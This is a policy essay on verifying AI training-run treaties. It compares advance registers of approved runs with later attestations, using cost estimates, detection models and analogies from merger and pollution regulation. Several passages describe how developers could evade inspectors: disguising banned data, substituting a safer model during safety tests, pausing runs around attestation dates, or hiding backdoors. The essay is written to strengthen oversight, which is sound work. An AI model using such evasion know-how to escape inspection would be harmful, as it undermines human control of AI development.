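Advance notice also leaves time to install monitoring devices. One option is a network tap, which copies data passing between servers or chips. Each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less if it saved everything, so the taps would record random samples. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code. Power meters are simpler but reveal less.

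Reinforcement learning reduces these advantages, because the model generates much of the data as it trains. The developer can file the starting model, the tasks and the scoring code, but not data that do not exist yet. Choi's method of fixing the order does not apply either. The inspector could still rerun a sample of the tasks on a stored checkpoint and compare the answers with those on file. That would test whether the data came from the declared model, but not whether the developer had designed the tasks to produce a particular result.

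### The records behind an attestation

An inspector would need roughly the following records to check an attestation for the example run. The sizes assume 1,000 checkpoints, each saved with everything needed to restart training from it, and the retention periods are suggestions.

| Record | Approximate size | Use | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of all the files below | Well under a megabyte for the checkpoints | Show that the files have not changed | Permanently |
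| Code, settings, random seeds and software versions | Gigabytes | Repeat a segment | Five years after the last use of the model |
| Chip logs, electricity records and cloud invoices | Gigabytes or more | Estimate compute independently | Five years after the last use of the model |
| Training data in the order used | 80 terabytes | Repeat a segment, search for banned material | Five years after the last use of the model |
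| Checkpoints | 3,500 terabytes | Repeat a segment, test the model at each stage | Until inspection ends, then one in ten |

Shavit's rule that developers keep transcripts until inspectors have examined them suits the checkpoints, which are large. But discarding nine in ten checkpoints makes each remaining segment ten times longer and more expensive to repeat, so the developer should wait until the authority has closed its inspection. Developers should keep the other records longer, because another company may build on the model years later and need its cumulative total. Baker and colleagues also point out that inspectors could analyse stored programs again once their tools improve, which might deter a developer who could fool today's tools.

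To show that nobody has altered a record, the developer must lodge a hash of it somewhere outside the developer's control. If the developer first lodges the hash with the attestation on 31 July, it shows only that the record has not changed since then. An attestation system could prevent this by requiring developers to lodge hashes every day with the authority or an independent timekeeper. The hashes would not reveal the records' contents, and no official would have to review or approve anything. Attestations would then have much of the value of advance filing as evidence, but would not give the authority a chance to stop the run.

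A hash cannot show that a record was true. If an engineer edits a chip log before anyone computes its hash, the false log will always match that hash. The inspector therefore needs some records that the developer did not make, such as invoices and electricity bills, and employees who can tell her what happened.

### Did the declared run follow the rules?

Once the inspector is satisfied that the code, data and checkpoints are genuine, she can test them against the rules. Checking a FLOP limit takes only arithmetic. A ban on certain data is harder to enforce because a developer can disguise the data, for example by encoding genetic sequences so they don't look like genetic data. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the statistics of the data with those of ordinary text, tracing samples to their sources, and using another AI model to look for anything unusual.

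Code could also mislead the inspector by appearing to train a model while copying in parameters that the developer had computed elsewhere. She could require code in a standard form, in which parameters change only through the usual training calculation. The developer could also substitute a safer model whenever someone asks a safety question, so the inspector must make sure that she tests the model in the final checkpoint.

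An inspector will miss some facts no matter when she checks. Choi and colleagues say that their tests cannot yet detect a backdoor (a hidden response to a particular input) added with a little extra data or a tiny change to the parameters. Testing the finished model can show that it has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one does not prove that it has none.

### Why the purpose is hardest to verify

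Baker and colleagues limit their methods to rules that can be expressed as measurable properties of models, data and code. A developer's purpose is not such a property, because it is a plan in somebody's mind. Shavit notes that beneficial and criminal training use the same hardware. The computation can also be identical. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous could help a drug company avoid them or a criminal choose one. Both users could have trained it on the same data with the same code, so every re-run segment would match and the check would not reveal the purpose.

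Filing after the run instead of before it would help only a little. Before the run, the authority has the developer's account of its plans. By the time of an attestation, the model may have been in use for some weeks, and usage logs could contradict a claim that it served only hospitals. But the logs wouldn't show how the model will be used next year, or how a copy is used on someone else's chips.

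The people involved in a training run know more about its purpose than inspectors can learn from the chips. Inspectors could interview engineers separately about what their managers asked them to build, and protect employees who report a different aim from the one in the filing. Baker and colleagues include both methods among their layers of verification, but are unsure how well these would work against a small, loyal group.

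A treaty should therefore use the stated purpose to decide which questions to ask, and attach legal limits to things an inspector can measure. A permit for a medical model, for example, could list the datasets the developer may use, the tests it must run and the customers who may have access. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for military models, with limits on the use of weapons data, but warn that a small model may be enough for a narrow military task. Such a model could fall below every threshold in the treaty.

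## Does either timing make a covert run more likely to be caught?

An inspector can use logs and checkpoints to examine a run only if they know it took place. A developer hiding a run will not apply for a certificate beforehand, and if the law requires an attestation afterwards, its officer will sign a false one. An authority that relied on filings alone would therefore learn only about the runs that developers chose to report.

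The filings become useful when officials can compare them with evidence from elsewhere, such as a tip or a satellite image. Their timing then affects how quickly that evidence amounts to proof of a violation, and how many false statements people have to sign to keep the run hidden.

### Finding a run without the developer's help

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking AI chips over searching for secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread one run over many sites, so even a complete list of large data centres might not reveal the run. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

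New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Chips sold before the treaty are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, but that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for. If those chips were comparable to H100s, they could fill about ninety clusters like the one in the earlier example, where 11,000 chips performed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 80 days.

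A hidden cluster also needs electricity and cooling. The smaller the cluster, the harder these are to notice. The descriptions below come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The times assume H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

| Chips | Power | What an outsider could notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A cooling plant far too large for the building | 3 days | 3 months |
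| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 2.4 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 24 years |

The example run falls just within the range that satellites can detect. But a run just over a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would need only about 3,200 chips to finish in 90 days, and one just over MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ would need about 320. Enforcing a stricter treaty would therefore require finding much smaller sites.

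The satellite estimate is based on one test of an image classifier, which recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. It also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Electricity records would narrow the search, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw a steady load day and night, as data centres do.

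Erben and colleagues suggest making cloud providers identify every customer with access to more than a set amount of compute, much as banks must under money-laundering rules. The regulator could also map large clusters and their owners, using company announcements, mandatory reports, and chip sellers' records of large transactions. Erben and colleagues would keep satellite images and other intrusive monitoring as a last resort, for developers suspected of persistent fraud. But they had in mind a regulator supervising companies, and states that distrust each other would probably use satellite images from the start.

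An unexpectedly capable finished model can also suggest an undeclared run. Performance tends to improve predictably with training compute, so a regulator could estimate from a model's test scores how much compute it took. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, treats unexpected capability only as a reason to investigate, because nobody can yet predict reliably what a given amount of training will produce. The test also comes too late to stop the run, and it requires access to a model that the developer may be keeping secret.

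### When a sighting becomes a violation

Suppose an intelligence agency learns on 1 May that 11,000 chips at a known data centre have been training one model for a month. If the authority keeps a register of approved runs, an official can look up the site that day. If she finds no certificate, the run is a violation, whatever the developer says about its size or purpose.

If the country requires only attestations, the same sighting is ambiguous, because the developer may be training a permitted model that it intends to report in July. Unless the run has already passed an absolute limit, the official would have to show that it broke some other rule, and she may know only the run's location.

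Scher makes a similar argument about research projects that developers would have to register in advance. If a project is unregistered, either the authorities misclassified it or somebody bypassed registration, which is itself a flagrant violation. This makes it harder to invent an innocent explanation.

Approval adds nothing to this benefit. A register of runs for which developers had only given notice would expose an unlisted run just as quickly, because the official needs only a list that should have been complete when the run began.

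A simple model shows how much the timing might matter. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose outside evidence exposes hidden runs at a constant rate of 0.1 a month, so that a run which never stopped would stay secret for ten months on average. The chance that evidence emerges within t months is

1 − e^(−0.1t).

For a three-month run, this gives 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. With a register, the authority can prove the violation as soon as the evidence emerges.

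With attestations, the regulator must also wait for the filing that should have listed the run. A run that starts on a random date starts, on average, six months before the year ends. If the annual attestation is due 90 days after year-end, it arrives about nine months after the run starts. A quarterly attestation due 15 days after the quarter ends arrives an average of two months after the start, but it helps catch the run in time only if developers must list runs that are still under way.

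| Filing system | Average wait from the start of the run to the filing that should list it | Chance of proving the violation before a three-month run ends |
|---|---|---|
| Register of approved or notified runs | None | 26% |
| Quarterly attestation that includes runs under way | 2 months | 22% |
| Quarterly attestation of finished runs only | 5 months | 0% |
| Annual attestation | 9 months | 0% |

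The 22% is lower than the 26% because one run in six starts so early in the quarter that it ends before the filing is due. Quarterly attestations would also give the authority less time to act. When it can prove the violation before the run ends, it has about four weeks left on average, compared with almost seven under a register.

The difference between 26% and 22% is small compared with the uncertainty about the rate, which nobody has measured. If a government hid the run well enough to cut the rate to 0.02 a month, the register would help to catch only 6% of such runs in time. If chip tracking and informants raised the rate to 0.5, it would help to catch 78%. Better evidence would therefore help catch far more runs than replacing a good quarterly attestation with a register, although replacing an annual attestation would make a large difference.

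An attestation system could also shorten the wait by letting the authority ask questions between filings. After the sighting on 1 May, the developer might have five days to state in writing whether a covered run was under way at the site. If it lied, the authority could compare its false statement with the evidence. If it refused to answer, the refusal could count as a breach of the treaty, an option Baker and colleagues note for parties that will not cooperate with verification.

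### How many people have to lie, and how often?

So far the comparison favours filing in advance. Defenders of attestations can reply that a developer required only to apply for permission can hide a run by saying nothing, without anyone having to sign a false document. If attestations are due every quarter, someone who knows about the run has to lie every three months, and one of the signers may eventually refuse or tell the authority.

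Scher proposes attestations of this kind for organizations that might carry out banned research. At least five employees from different divisions would periodically sign a statement that no such work was under way or planned. Suppose five people know about a hidden training run, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it whenever a filing is due. These numbers are also invented. Eight quarterly filings over two years give 40 chances, so the probability that somebody exposes the run is

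1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

Two annual filings in the same period give ten chances, and the probability falls to about 10%.

Much of this effect would come after the run ended. Usually only one quarterly filing would fall within a three-month run, and the five signers would have about a 5% chance of exposing the run then.

The calculation also assumes that each signature is an independent decision, which is doubtful. An employee who keeps quiet in April will probably keep quiet in July, and by then she has more to lose because she has signed a false statement. The developer can also choose signers for their loyalty, and the signers may watch one another, so none of them feels free to speak.

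Suppose instead that 5% of employees would ever expose a hidden run, and that they would do so the first time they had to lie. With five informed signers, the probability of exposure would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, whether they signed once or eight times. More frequent filings would therefore not help the authority, but involving more people would, provided that they learned about the run.

The truth probably lies between these two assumptions. Over two years, an engineer may quarrel with her manager or leave the company, and the next filing could prompt her to speak up when she would otherwise have stayed silent.

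Rewards and protection for whistleblowers could make that more likely. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If such measures raised the chance in the first calculation from 1% to 3% per signature, the run would have a 26% chance of being exposed over two annual filings, not far below the 33% for quarterly filings without these measures.

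People who don't sign an attestation could also inform on a covert run. Erben and colleagues propose protecting employees of cloud providers as well as those of developers, and the EU AI Act already extends the Union's whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act. A developer that rents its chips can't choose the provider's staff for their loyalty. If inspectors may interview staff, as they may under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an attestation would give them a list of signatories to interview and a precise statement to ask each one about.

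None of this works well against a small project run by a government. An intelligence service can keep the group small, vet its members and order them to sign false attestations. Scher considers attestations by several employees cheap and easy to introduce, but expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary.

An advance filing can create some of the same pressure if every application includes a statement, signed by perhaps five people, that no other covered run is under way or has taken place since the last application. If the developer applies for four runs in two years, the first calculation gives an 18% chance that somebody exposes the hidden run. With eight applications, it gives 33%, the same as for quarterly attestations.

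The developer controls how often it applies for authorization, so a company whose only large run is hidden would never have to sign anything. The treaty could close this gap by requiring every owner of a large cluster to sign a short completeness statement in any quarter when it did not apply.

### Over-budget runs, disguised runs and hidden chips

With an advance register, the easiest violator to catch is a developer that quietly exceeds its declared compute budget. In the earlier example, the authority knows where the run is taking place and that it should end on 20 June. If the same chips are still training the same model on 5 July, an inspector has a specific discrepancy to pursue. With attestations alone, she would have no end date to compare with what she saw.

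Disguised runs are harder to catch because the developer will have an explanation for them. For example, it may declare the cluster but say that the chips are answering users' requests, which requires no certificate. To test that claim, the authority needs an attestation that accounts for all the chips' time, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting.

The method depends on inspectors being able to tell training from inference. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult using measurements such as power use if a state is trying to mislead the inspectors. They suggest limiting the connections between chips instead. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast links to each other but outside links fast enough only for text, which would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. An authority could ask for these limits when a developer first declares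 that a cluster is for inference, so that it has less to check every quarter.

Reviewing applications in advance can also expose secret work done elsewhere. Scher points out that a developer with a covert project on a small hidden cluster may want to use its discoveries in a larger run on monitored chips. If the developer has to submit its code beforehand, reviewers may notice a training method that doesn't come from any research it has declared.

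Neither kind of filing does much to expose a run on hidden chips. Once someone finds the site, a register of runs adds almost nothing, because an undeclared cluster already violates a treaty that requires states to declare their chips. The important register in this case is the one that lists chips and their locations. An attestation that covers hardware as well as runs would at least force a company's officers to lie about the hidden chips.

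Koopmanschap and Barten argue that searching for hidden chips is mainly a task for the start of a treaty. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory, a violator can use only the chips it hid when the treaty began. Those chips would become less competitive as they aged, though better algorithms would let the violator do more with them.

States that found a suspicious building would still need to get inside it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which that state has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this power. An AI treaty that depended on such inspections would need to make them more routine, for example by having the treaty body start them automatically when certain evidence appeared.

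### What happened when mergers no longer needed notice

Nobody has tested these filing systems on AI developers, but American merger law provides a natural experiment on advance notice. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait 10 to 30 days before completing it. Before the act, rival companies often merged quietly, hoping it would be impractical to separate them by the time officials found out.

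In 2001 Congress raised the size at which companies had to notify the antitrust agencies of a merger, from between $10 million and $15 million to $50 million. The change did not legalize any mergers, and the agencies could still challenge smaller ones, but they had to find out about them on their own.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell to almost zero. Wollmann's later summary of the study, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, says notifications fell by 70% and investigations by 90%. Mergers between direct competitors, which are the most likely to harm customers, rose sharply compared with other mergers of the same size. This did not happen among the largest mergers, which still required notice. Wollmann concludes that companies had previously avoided merging with direct competitors because they expected the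 agencies to examine the mergers.

Critics questioned whether the additional mergers did any harm. Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) accepts that merger activity increased, but notes that Wollmann himself acknowledged his data could not show that the new mergers were anticompetitive.

Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of this criticism. It examines about 4,000 American centres that changed owners between 1996 and 2017, around half of them in deals that required notice. When a deal required notice and would have left a local market highly concentrated, the authorities forced the buyer to give up the centre in up to about 90% of cases. They almost never did so when a similar deal was exempt, even if it created a monopoly. After exempt deals that greatly reduced competition,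 patients' survival rates fell by two percentage points, from a base of 86%.

These results strongly support the idea that an authority can't enforce a rule against events it doesn't know about. They also suggest that developers who expect officials to examine a run may never start it, a benefit the detection model leaves out. When it's unclear whether a run would be acceptable, this deterrent could matter more than the chance of getting caught.

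The comparison is weaker for developers who are determined to hide their runs. The law had exempted the companies in Wollmann's study from filing, so they broke no filing rule. A developer with a covert run would already be disobeying the law, and a duty to give notice would not make it report the run. Wollmann's evidence therefore applies best to runs that developers would report if they had to.

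Wollmann also compares advance notice with no notice, whereas treaty negotiators might choose between advance notice and a later attestation. The closest thing to an attestation in his setting was a rule requiring listed companies to publish their total spending on acquisitions each year. He could later use those totals to work out the size of some unannounced deals, but the totals evidently did not lead the agencies to challenge many such deals. A yearly total is much less informative than a signed list, so a detailed attestation might have worked better.

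The exemption also affected what companies told the public. Law firms warned clients that announcing a small merger could attract the authorities' attention. By the end of the period Wollmann studied, mergers with undisclosed prices had increased by nearly 50% relative to those with published prices. Similarly, if AI developers did not have to report runs in advance, they would have a reason to say less about their chips and plans, and outsiders could lose some of the public evidence they use to find clusters.

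### What happened when polluters knew the schedule

Attestations are due on known dates. A study of American air pollution gives some evidence of how people respond to predictable checks. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency lets many monitoring stations measure particles in the air only once every six days, and publishes the calendar a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

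The air around these stations contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. Zou found no comparable gap around stations that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a station on the six-day schedule closed. The gap was almost zero in counties with recent clean air, but exceeded 7% in counties where pollution had come close to the legal limit. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to pollute less.

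The average effect is small, and a quarterly attestation covers more than a single day. If an officer has to account for every day from April to June, the developer can't make her statement true by complying only on the last day. But a badly written attestation could make that possible. If the officer had to attest only that no undeclared run was in progress on 30 June, the developer could save a checkpoint on 29 June, stop the chips, and resume on 1 July. It would lose about two days of an 80-day run, and its officer could sign truthfully.

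Inspections that always followed a filing would be just as easy to plan around. The authority should therefore choose some inspection dates at random and give little warning. It should also look at when gaps in the records occur. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a test for whether local governments shut down pollution monitors when they expect bad air. Inspectors could similarly check whether gaps in chip logs tend to occur when other evidence, such as power use, suggests heavy training.

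Zou's findings also cast doubt on the detection model's assumption that hidden runs start on random dates. A developer that knows when attestations are due can choose its start date to avoid them. A three-month run that begins on 1 April will be over by the end of June, before the quarterly attestation is due on 15 July. The chance of proving the violation in time would then fall from 22% to zero. With a register, the chance would still be 26%, because a certificate has to exist on whatever day the run begins. An authority that used attestations could recover some of the difference by demanding extra ones on dates that developers could not predict.

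## What does each system cost developers and regulators?

A register of approved runs lets an official recognize a hidden run on the day someone finds it, but it also makes honest developers file and wait for approval before every covered run. Attesting afterwards removes that wait. A fair comparison has to count the hours spent on forms, the time chips sit idle, the confidential information developers disclose, and the staff needed to read the filings.

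### The hours spent on forms

When BIS proposed quarterly reports in 2024, it estimated in the Federal Register that the paperwork would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year. BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. If all 15 filed, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 per quarterly filing. If an hour of an engineer's or lawyer's time costs $150, that comes to about $50,000 a year per company. If only five companies filed, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each.

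BIS did not break the hours down by task, and it gave no figure for the cost in dollars or for its own staff. It did not say whether the hours included the safety tests whose results companies would have to report. A treaty attestation would also require the signing officer to make their own inquiry.

Storing and checking the evidence behind a filing costs far more than completing the form. The earlier run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 11,000 H100 chips 80 days, or 21 million chip-hours, which comes to $53 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. Its checkpoints fill about 3,500 terabytes, and storing them for three months at $20 per terabyte a month would cost $210,000, four times what the company spends on paperwork each year. Re-running 29 of the 1,000 segments and applying the cheaper tests to the rest would take about 4% of the original compute, or $2.2 million.

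An authority needs this evidence whether it collects certificates or attestations, so if an attestation system costs only $50,000 per company, nobody is checking the statements.

Some commenters wanted BIS to ask for more. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It proposed that each company's first report cover all its relevant activities to date, that companies report unforeseen model behaviour within a week, and that they hand over the raw data from their safety tests, with anonymized profiles of the testers. Chaudhry rightly argues that averages can hide a rare but catastrophic result, but raw data are useful only if the agency has people who can analyse them. These requests would probably increase the agency's work more than the companies'.

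### Thirty days of waiting

The smaller example run, on 512 chips, costs about $150,000 at the assumed rental price. Leaving the chips idle throughout a 30-day review would cost another $920,000.

Larger runs take longer, so a fixed wait adds a smaller percentage to their cost. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s, according to Erben and colleagues, and used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% of the chips' peak throughput, that would take 68 days. Thirty idle days on the same cluster would waste 11.8 million chip-hours, worth $29.5 million, and add 44% to the cost of chip time.

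Each extra dollar in the hourly price adds $11.8 million to the result. A company that owns its chips loses less. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Spread over four years, that price comes to $0.89 per chip-hour, and the 30 days would cost $10.5 million before electricity, buildings and staff.

These are worst cases, because a company with other work could use its chips to serve customers or train an already approved model instead of leaving them idle. But it could not always fill the time with experiments. A trial run at 1% of the size of a 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP run takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so it would need its own certificate under a treaty that required approval for runs of 10²² FLOP or more.

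A developer can also file while it is still preparing the training run. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows the model's design, rough number of parameters and amount of data one to three months before training starts, and runs its last scaling experiments two to six weeks before. They put the final commitment of chips at a few days to two weeks before the start in one passage, and at three to four weeks in another.

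If the developer could file only after that final commitment, a 30-day review would delay the start by two days to almost four weeks. Each day of delay costs about $1 million for the 16,384 chips. Filing at the design stage would remove the delay, but the plan under review might still change. An authority could accept the early filing with a ceiling on compute, then use the last week to check only what had changed. Reviewing the final code from scratch would bring back most of the delay.

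Attestation lets a developer start training without waiting, but the model may be banned after the run is finished. If officials decide that an 80-day run broke the rules and ban the model, the developer loses all 80 days of compute. Leaving the chips idle for 30 days while waiting for approval would cost 37.5% as much. A developer that cared only about chip costs would therefore prefer to wait for a binding approval if it thought the chance of a later ban was above 37.5%. If early filing cut the wait to three days, the threshold would fall to about 4%. For a run close to a legal limit, advance approval could well be cheaper for the developer.

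### What the filing gives away

Under MIRI's procedure, a developer submits its most sensitive material, including all the training code. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal. The version from If Anyone Builds It would forbid the treaty body to share information about a declared run unless it found a violation. Every member state would then receive enough information to judge whether a violation had occurred, so rival governments might learn some of the methods of a company accused of exceeding its limits.

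BIS promised to keep the information confidential under the Defense Production Act, which allows disclosure only if the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Even with this legal protection, a single office holding every leading developer's plans would attract spies.

Erben and colleagues consider the number of chips and the length of a run less sensitive than the model's architecture or the size of its dataset, which is one reason they prefer compute estimates based on hardware. An authority could ask every applicant for the hardware figures and see the code only at the developer's site, or only when the figures looked wrong. But it would then lose the chance to spot a forbidden training method in the code before the run.

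Leaks can do more harm under advance authorization, because a rival that obtains an application learns what the company will build next. An attestation describes a model that may already be on sale, though the training method could still be secret. Attestation also exposes fewer runs to inspectors. If the authority audits one run in five, the code for the other four never leaves the company, whereas a reviewer who must approve every run examines all five.

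Better technology could let inspectors reach the same confidence while seeing less of a developer's work, but Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the verification methods they surveyed needed years of research. One of the options closer to being ready was a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the declared work without showing either to an inspector. They thought a version could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

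### How many filings would arrive?

The authority's workload would depend most on the treaty's threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over two years after the release of GPT-4, the first model known to have reached that scale. That averages about 15 a year.

The number has probably risen since, because the compute used for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, or about tenfold every 18 months. At that rate, runs above 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026 should be about as common as runs above 10²⁵ were in spring 2025, or roughly 15 a year. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, which suggests by the same reasoning that 50 to 100 have now passed 10²⁵, with between 15 and 50 new ones a year.

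Both estimates are probably low. Epoch AI searched recent releases, leaderboards and popular downloads, so its count leaves out models that companies did not release. Forecasts have also been very uncertain. Erben and colleagues projected between 25 and 2,007 models above 10²⁵ FLOP for dates from August 2025 to August 2026, and the actual count had passed the lower figure before that period began. Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the European threshold would cover far more companies than regulators expected. He reasoned that many companies could afford a $10 million run but very few had spent $100 million on one.

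Counts of released models are a poor guide to the number of training runs at 10²² FLOP, because many runs of that size are experiments that nobody releases. Even published models trained with that much compute can be small. One example in the EU's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, has 3.8 billion parameters and used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, more than seven times MIRI's reporting threshold.

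The world's stock of chips gives a rough idea of how many training runs take place each year. If 1% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips counted earlier ran at the speed of H100s and worked full time on runs averaging 10²³ FLOP, they would complete about 25,000 runs a year. The 1% is a guess, so the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower.

If two people each spend two weeks on an application and a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year, these volumes require one reviewer for every ten applications a year.

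| Threshold | Chip rental for the smallest covered run | Runs a year | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $175 million | About 15 | 2 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $17.5 million | 15 to 50 | 2 to 5 |
| 10²² FLOP | $17,500 | About 25,000 | 2,500 |

A handful of reviewers could handle the workload at the higher thresholds even if the estimates were several times too low. At the 10²² threshold, the authority would need to recruit 2,500 people who can read training code, competing for them with the companies it regulates. MIRI's ban on larger runs would reduce the number of experiments that support those runs, but it might push developers to do more runs of the permitted size.

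The workload under attestations depends on the number of organizations instead. If 1,000 organizations carried out the 25,000 runs, they would file 4,000 quarterly statements a year. The authority could inspect one statement in 20 with about 20 people, if each inspection took as long as a review. It would need so few people because it would not inspect the other 95%.

Erben and colleagues worry that officials may lack the capacity to assess every model above even the European threshold, since a full assessment takes much longer than reading a notice. They recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A threshold that high makes sense for a law that requires close study of each model. A treaty meant to find every run near a dangerous size would need a lower threshold for notices, and could reserve full review for the largest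 runs.

### How often would officials step in?

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people may begin 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the agency imposes a hold. The FDA put on hold 125 of the 1,410 applications it received in fiscal 2013, or about 9% (Lapteva and Pariser, 2016, *Investigational New Drug Applications*).

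Companies planning a large merger face a similar wait, usually 30 days. In fiscal 2023 they reported about 1,800 mergers, and the antitrust agencies demanded more information about 37, or 2%, according to the agencies' annual report to Congress. Neither percentage measures final refusals, because a company may satisfy the officials and proceed.

More than nine in ten applicants therefore waited without any formal intervention. The wait may still have been useful, because some companies will have improved or abandoned a bad plan before filing, as Wollmann's merger study suggests. But applicants who faced no intervention bore most of the cost. With 30 training runs a year above 10²⁵ FLOP and the FDA's 9% rate, officials would intervene about three times a year. If each applicant left 11,000 chips idle for 30 days, the total cost would be almost $600 million a year, or about $220 million per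 intervention. If the chips were idle for only three days, the cost per intervention would be about $22 million.

Both agencies can also let an applicant start before the 30 days end. A treaty authority could do the same for a run that closely resembled one it had already approved, which would avoid most of the delay without weakening the review of unusual plans.

### When one run becomes fifty

These calculations depend on an agreed definition of a run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard exists even for measuring training compute, and that the usual count covers only the final pre-training run, not earlier tests.

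The rules have to treat a resumed run as the same run as long as the model, data and budget stay the same. Erben and colleagues report that chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, which would be more than 500 interruptions over 68 days. Under a literal definition that counted every restart as a new run, Meta would need a new certificate eight times a day.

Continuous training creates the opposite difficulty, because the run may never end. According to Erben and colleagues, some developers may move towards updating a model indefinitely, so that compute builds up with no clear start or finish. Reinforcement learning makes this easier, because a developer can keep adding tasks without designing a new architecture.

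European guidelines offer one possible dividing line. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. California's vetoed SB 1047 would similarly have treated a model as new if fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which was 30% of the bill's main threshold.

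A treaty could adapt this by requiring a new certificate each time a model's total compute had grown by a third since its last certificate. A model whose compute grew tenfold would need eight certificates, since (4/3)⁸ ≈ 10. The treaty would have to count cumulative compute, as with small rounds of reinforcement learning.

Experiments are harder to fit into any rule based on single runs. Before a large run, a developer may train dozens of smaller models to compare designs. Erben and colleagues would exclude these from the final model's total because they do not change its parameters. That is reasonable when measuring what the final model can do, but each experiment above the threshold still produces a separate model. Fifty such experiments would require 50 applications, and reviewing them at 160 hours each would occupy five people for a year.

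The authority could approve the experiments as a batch. The developer might apply for up to 50 runs of at most 10²³ FLOP each over six months, on one cluster and with named datasets. No model could receive more than 10²³ FLOP in total, so the developer could not combine runs into a larger one. The developer would log each run before starting it, so if somebody noticed an undeclared run, its absence from the log would still expose it.

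A batch approval gives the reviewer less to examine, since the results of early experiments determine the later ones and much of the code does not exist yet. The authority would approve limits and would have to rely on inspections to check whether the developer stayed within them. That seems a fair trade for small runs. MIRI's carve-outs are the nearest equivalent in the draft treaties, and *If Anyone Builds It* would require a two-thirds vote of the treaty's Executive Council to create a carve-out. The council could not realistically vote on each laboratory's experiments, so it would have to define broad classes in advance and leave individual batches to its staff.

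Licensing the whole company would reduce the number of applications further. Officials would examine its security, staff and procedures once a year, and the company could then start covered runs without separate approval. But withdrawing a licence would stop everything the company does, so an official who would readily refuse one doubtful run may hesitate to close a laboratory with thousands of employees. The licence would also need to require the company to give notice of each large run.

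### Rules before the harm or liability after it

Economists have long compared safety rules, which apply before anyone is hurt, with liability, which makes whoever is responsible pay afterwards. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out the conditions that favour each. Liability works better when companies know more than officials about the risks of their activities and how to reduce them. It is also cheaper to administer, because courts deal only with cases where harm occurs. Rules work better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it might never be sued.

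Large training runs meet both conditions that favour rules. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could cause more damage than any company could pay for, and victims might never learn which model had helped. Human extinction, the outcome that worries MIRI most, would leave no one to sue. The threat of damages would do little to deter a company that expects to be bankrupt, or not to exist, if the worst happens.

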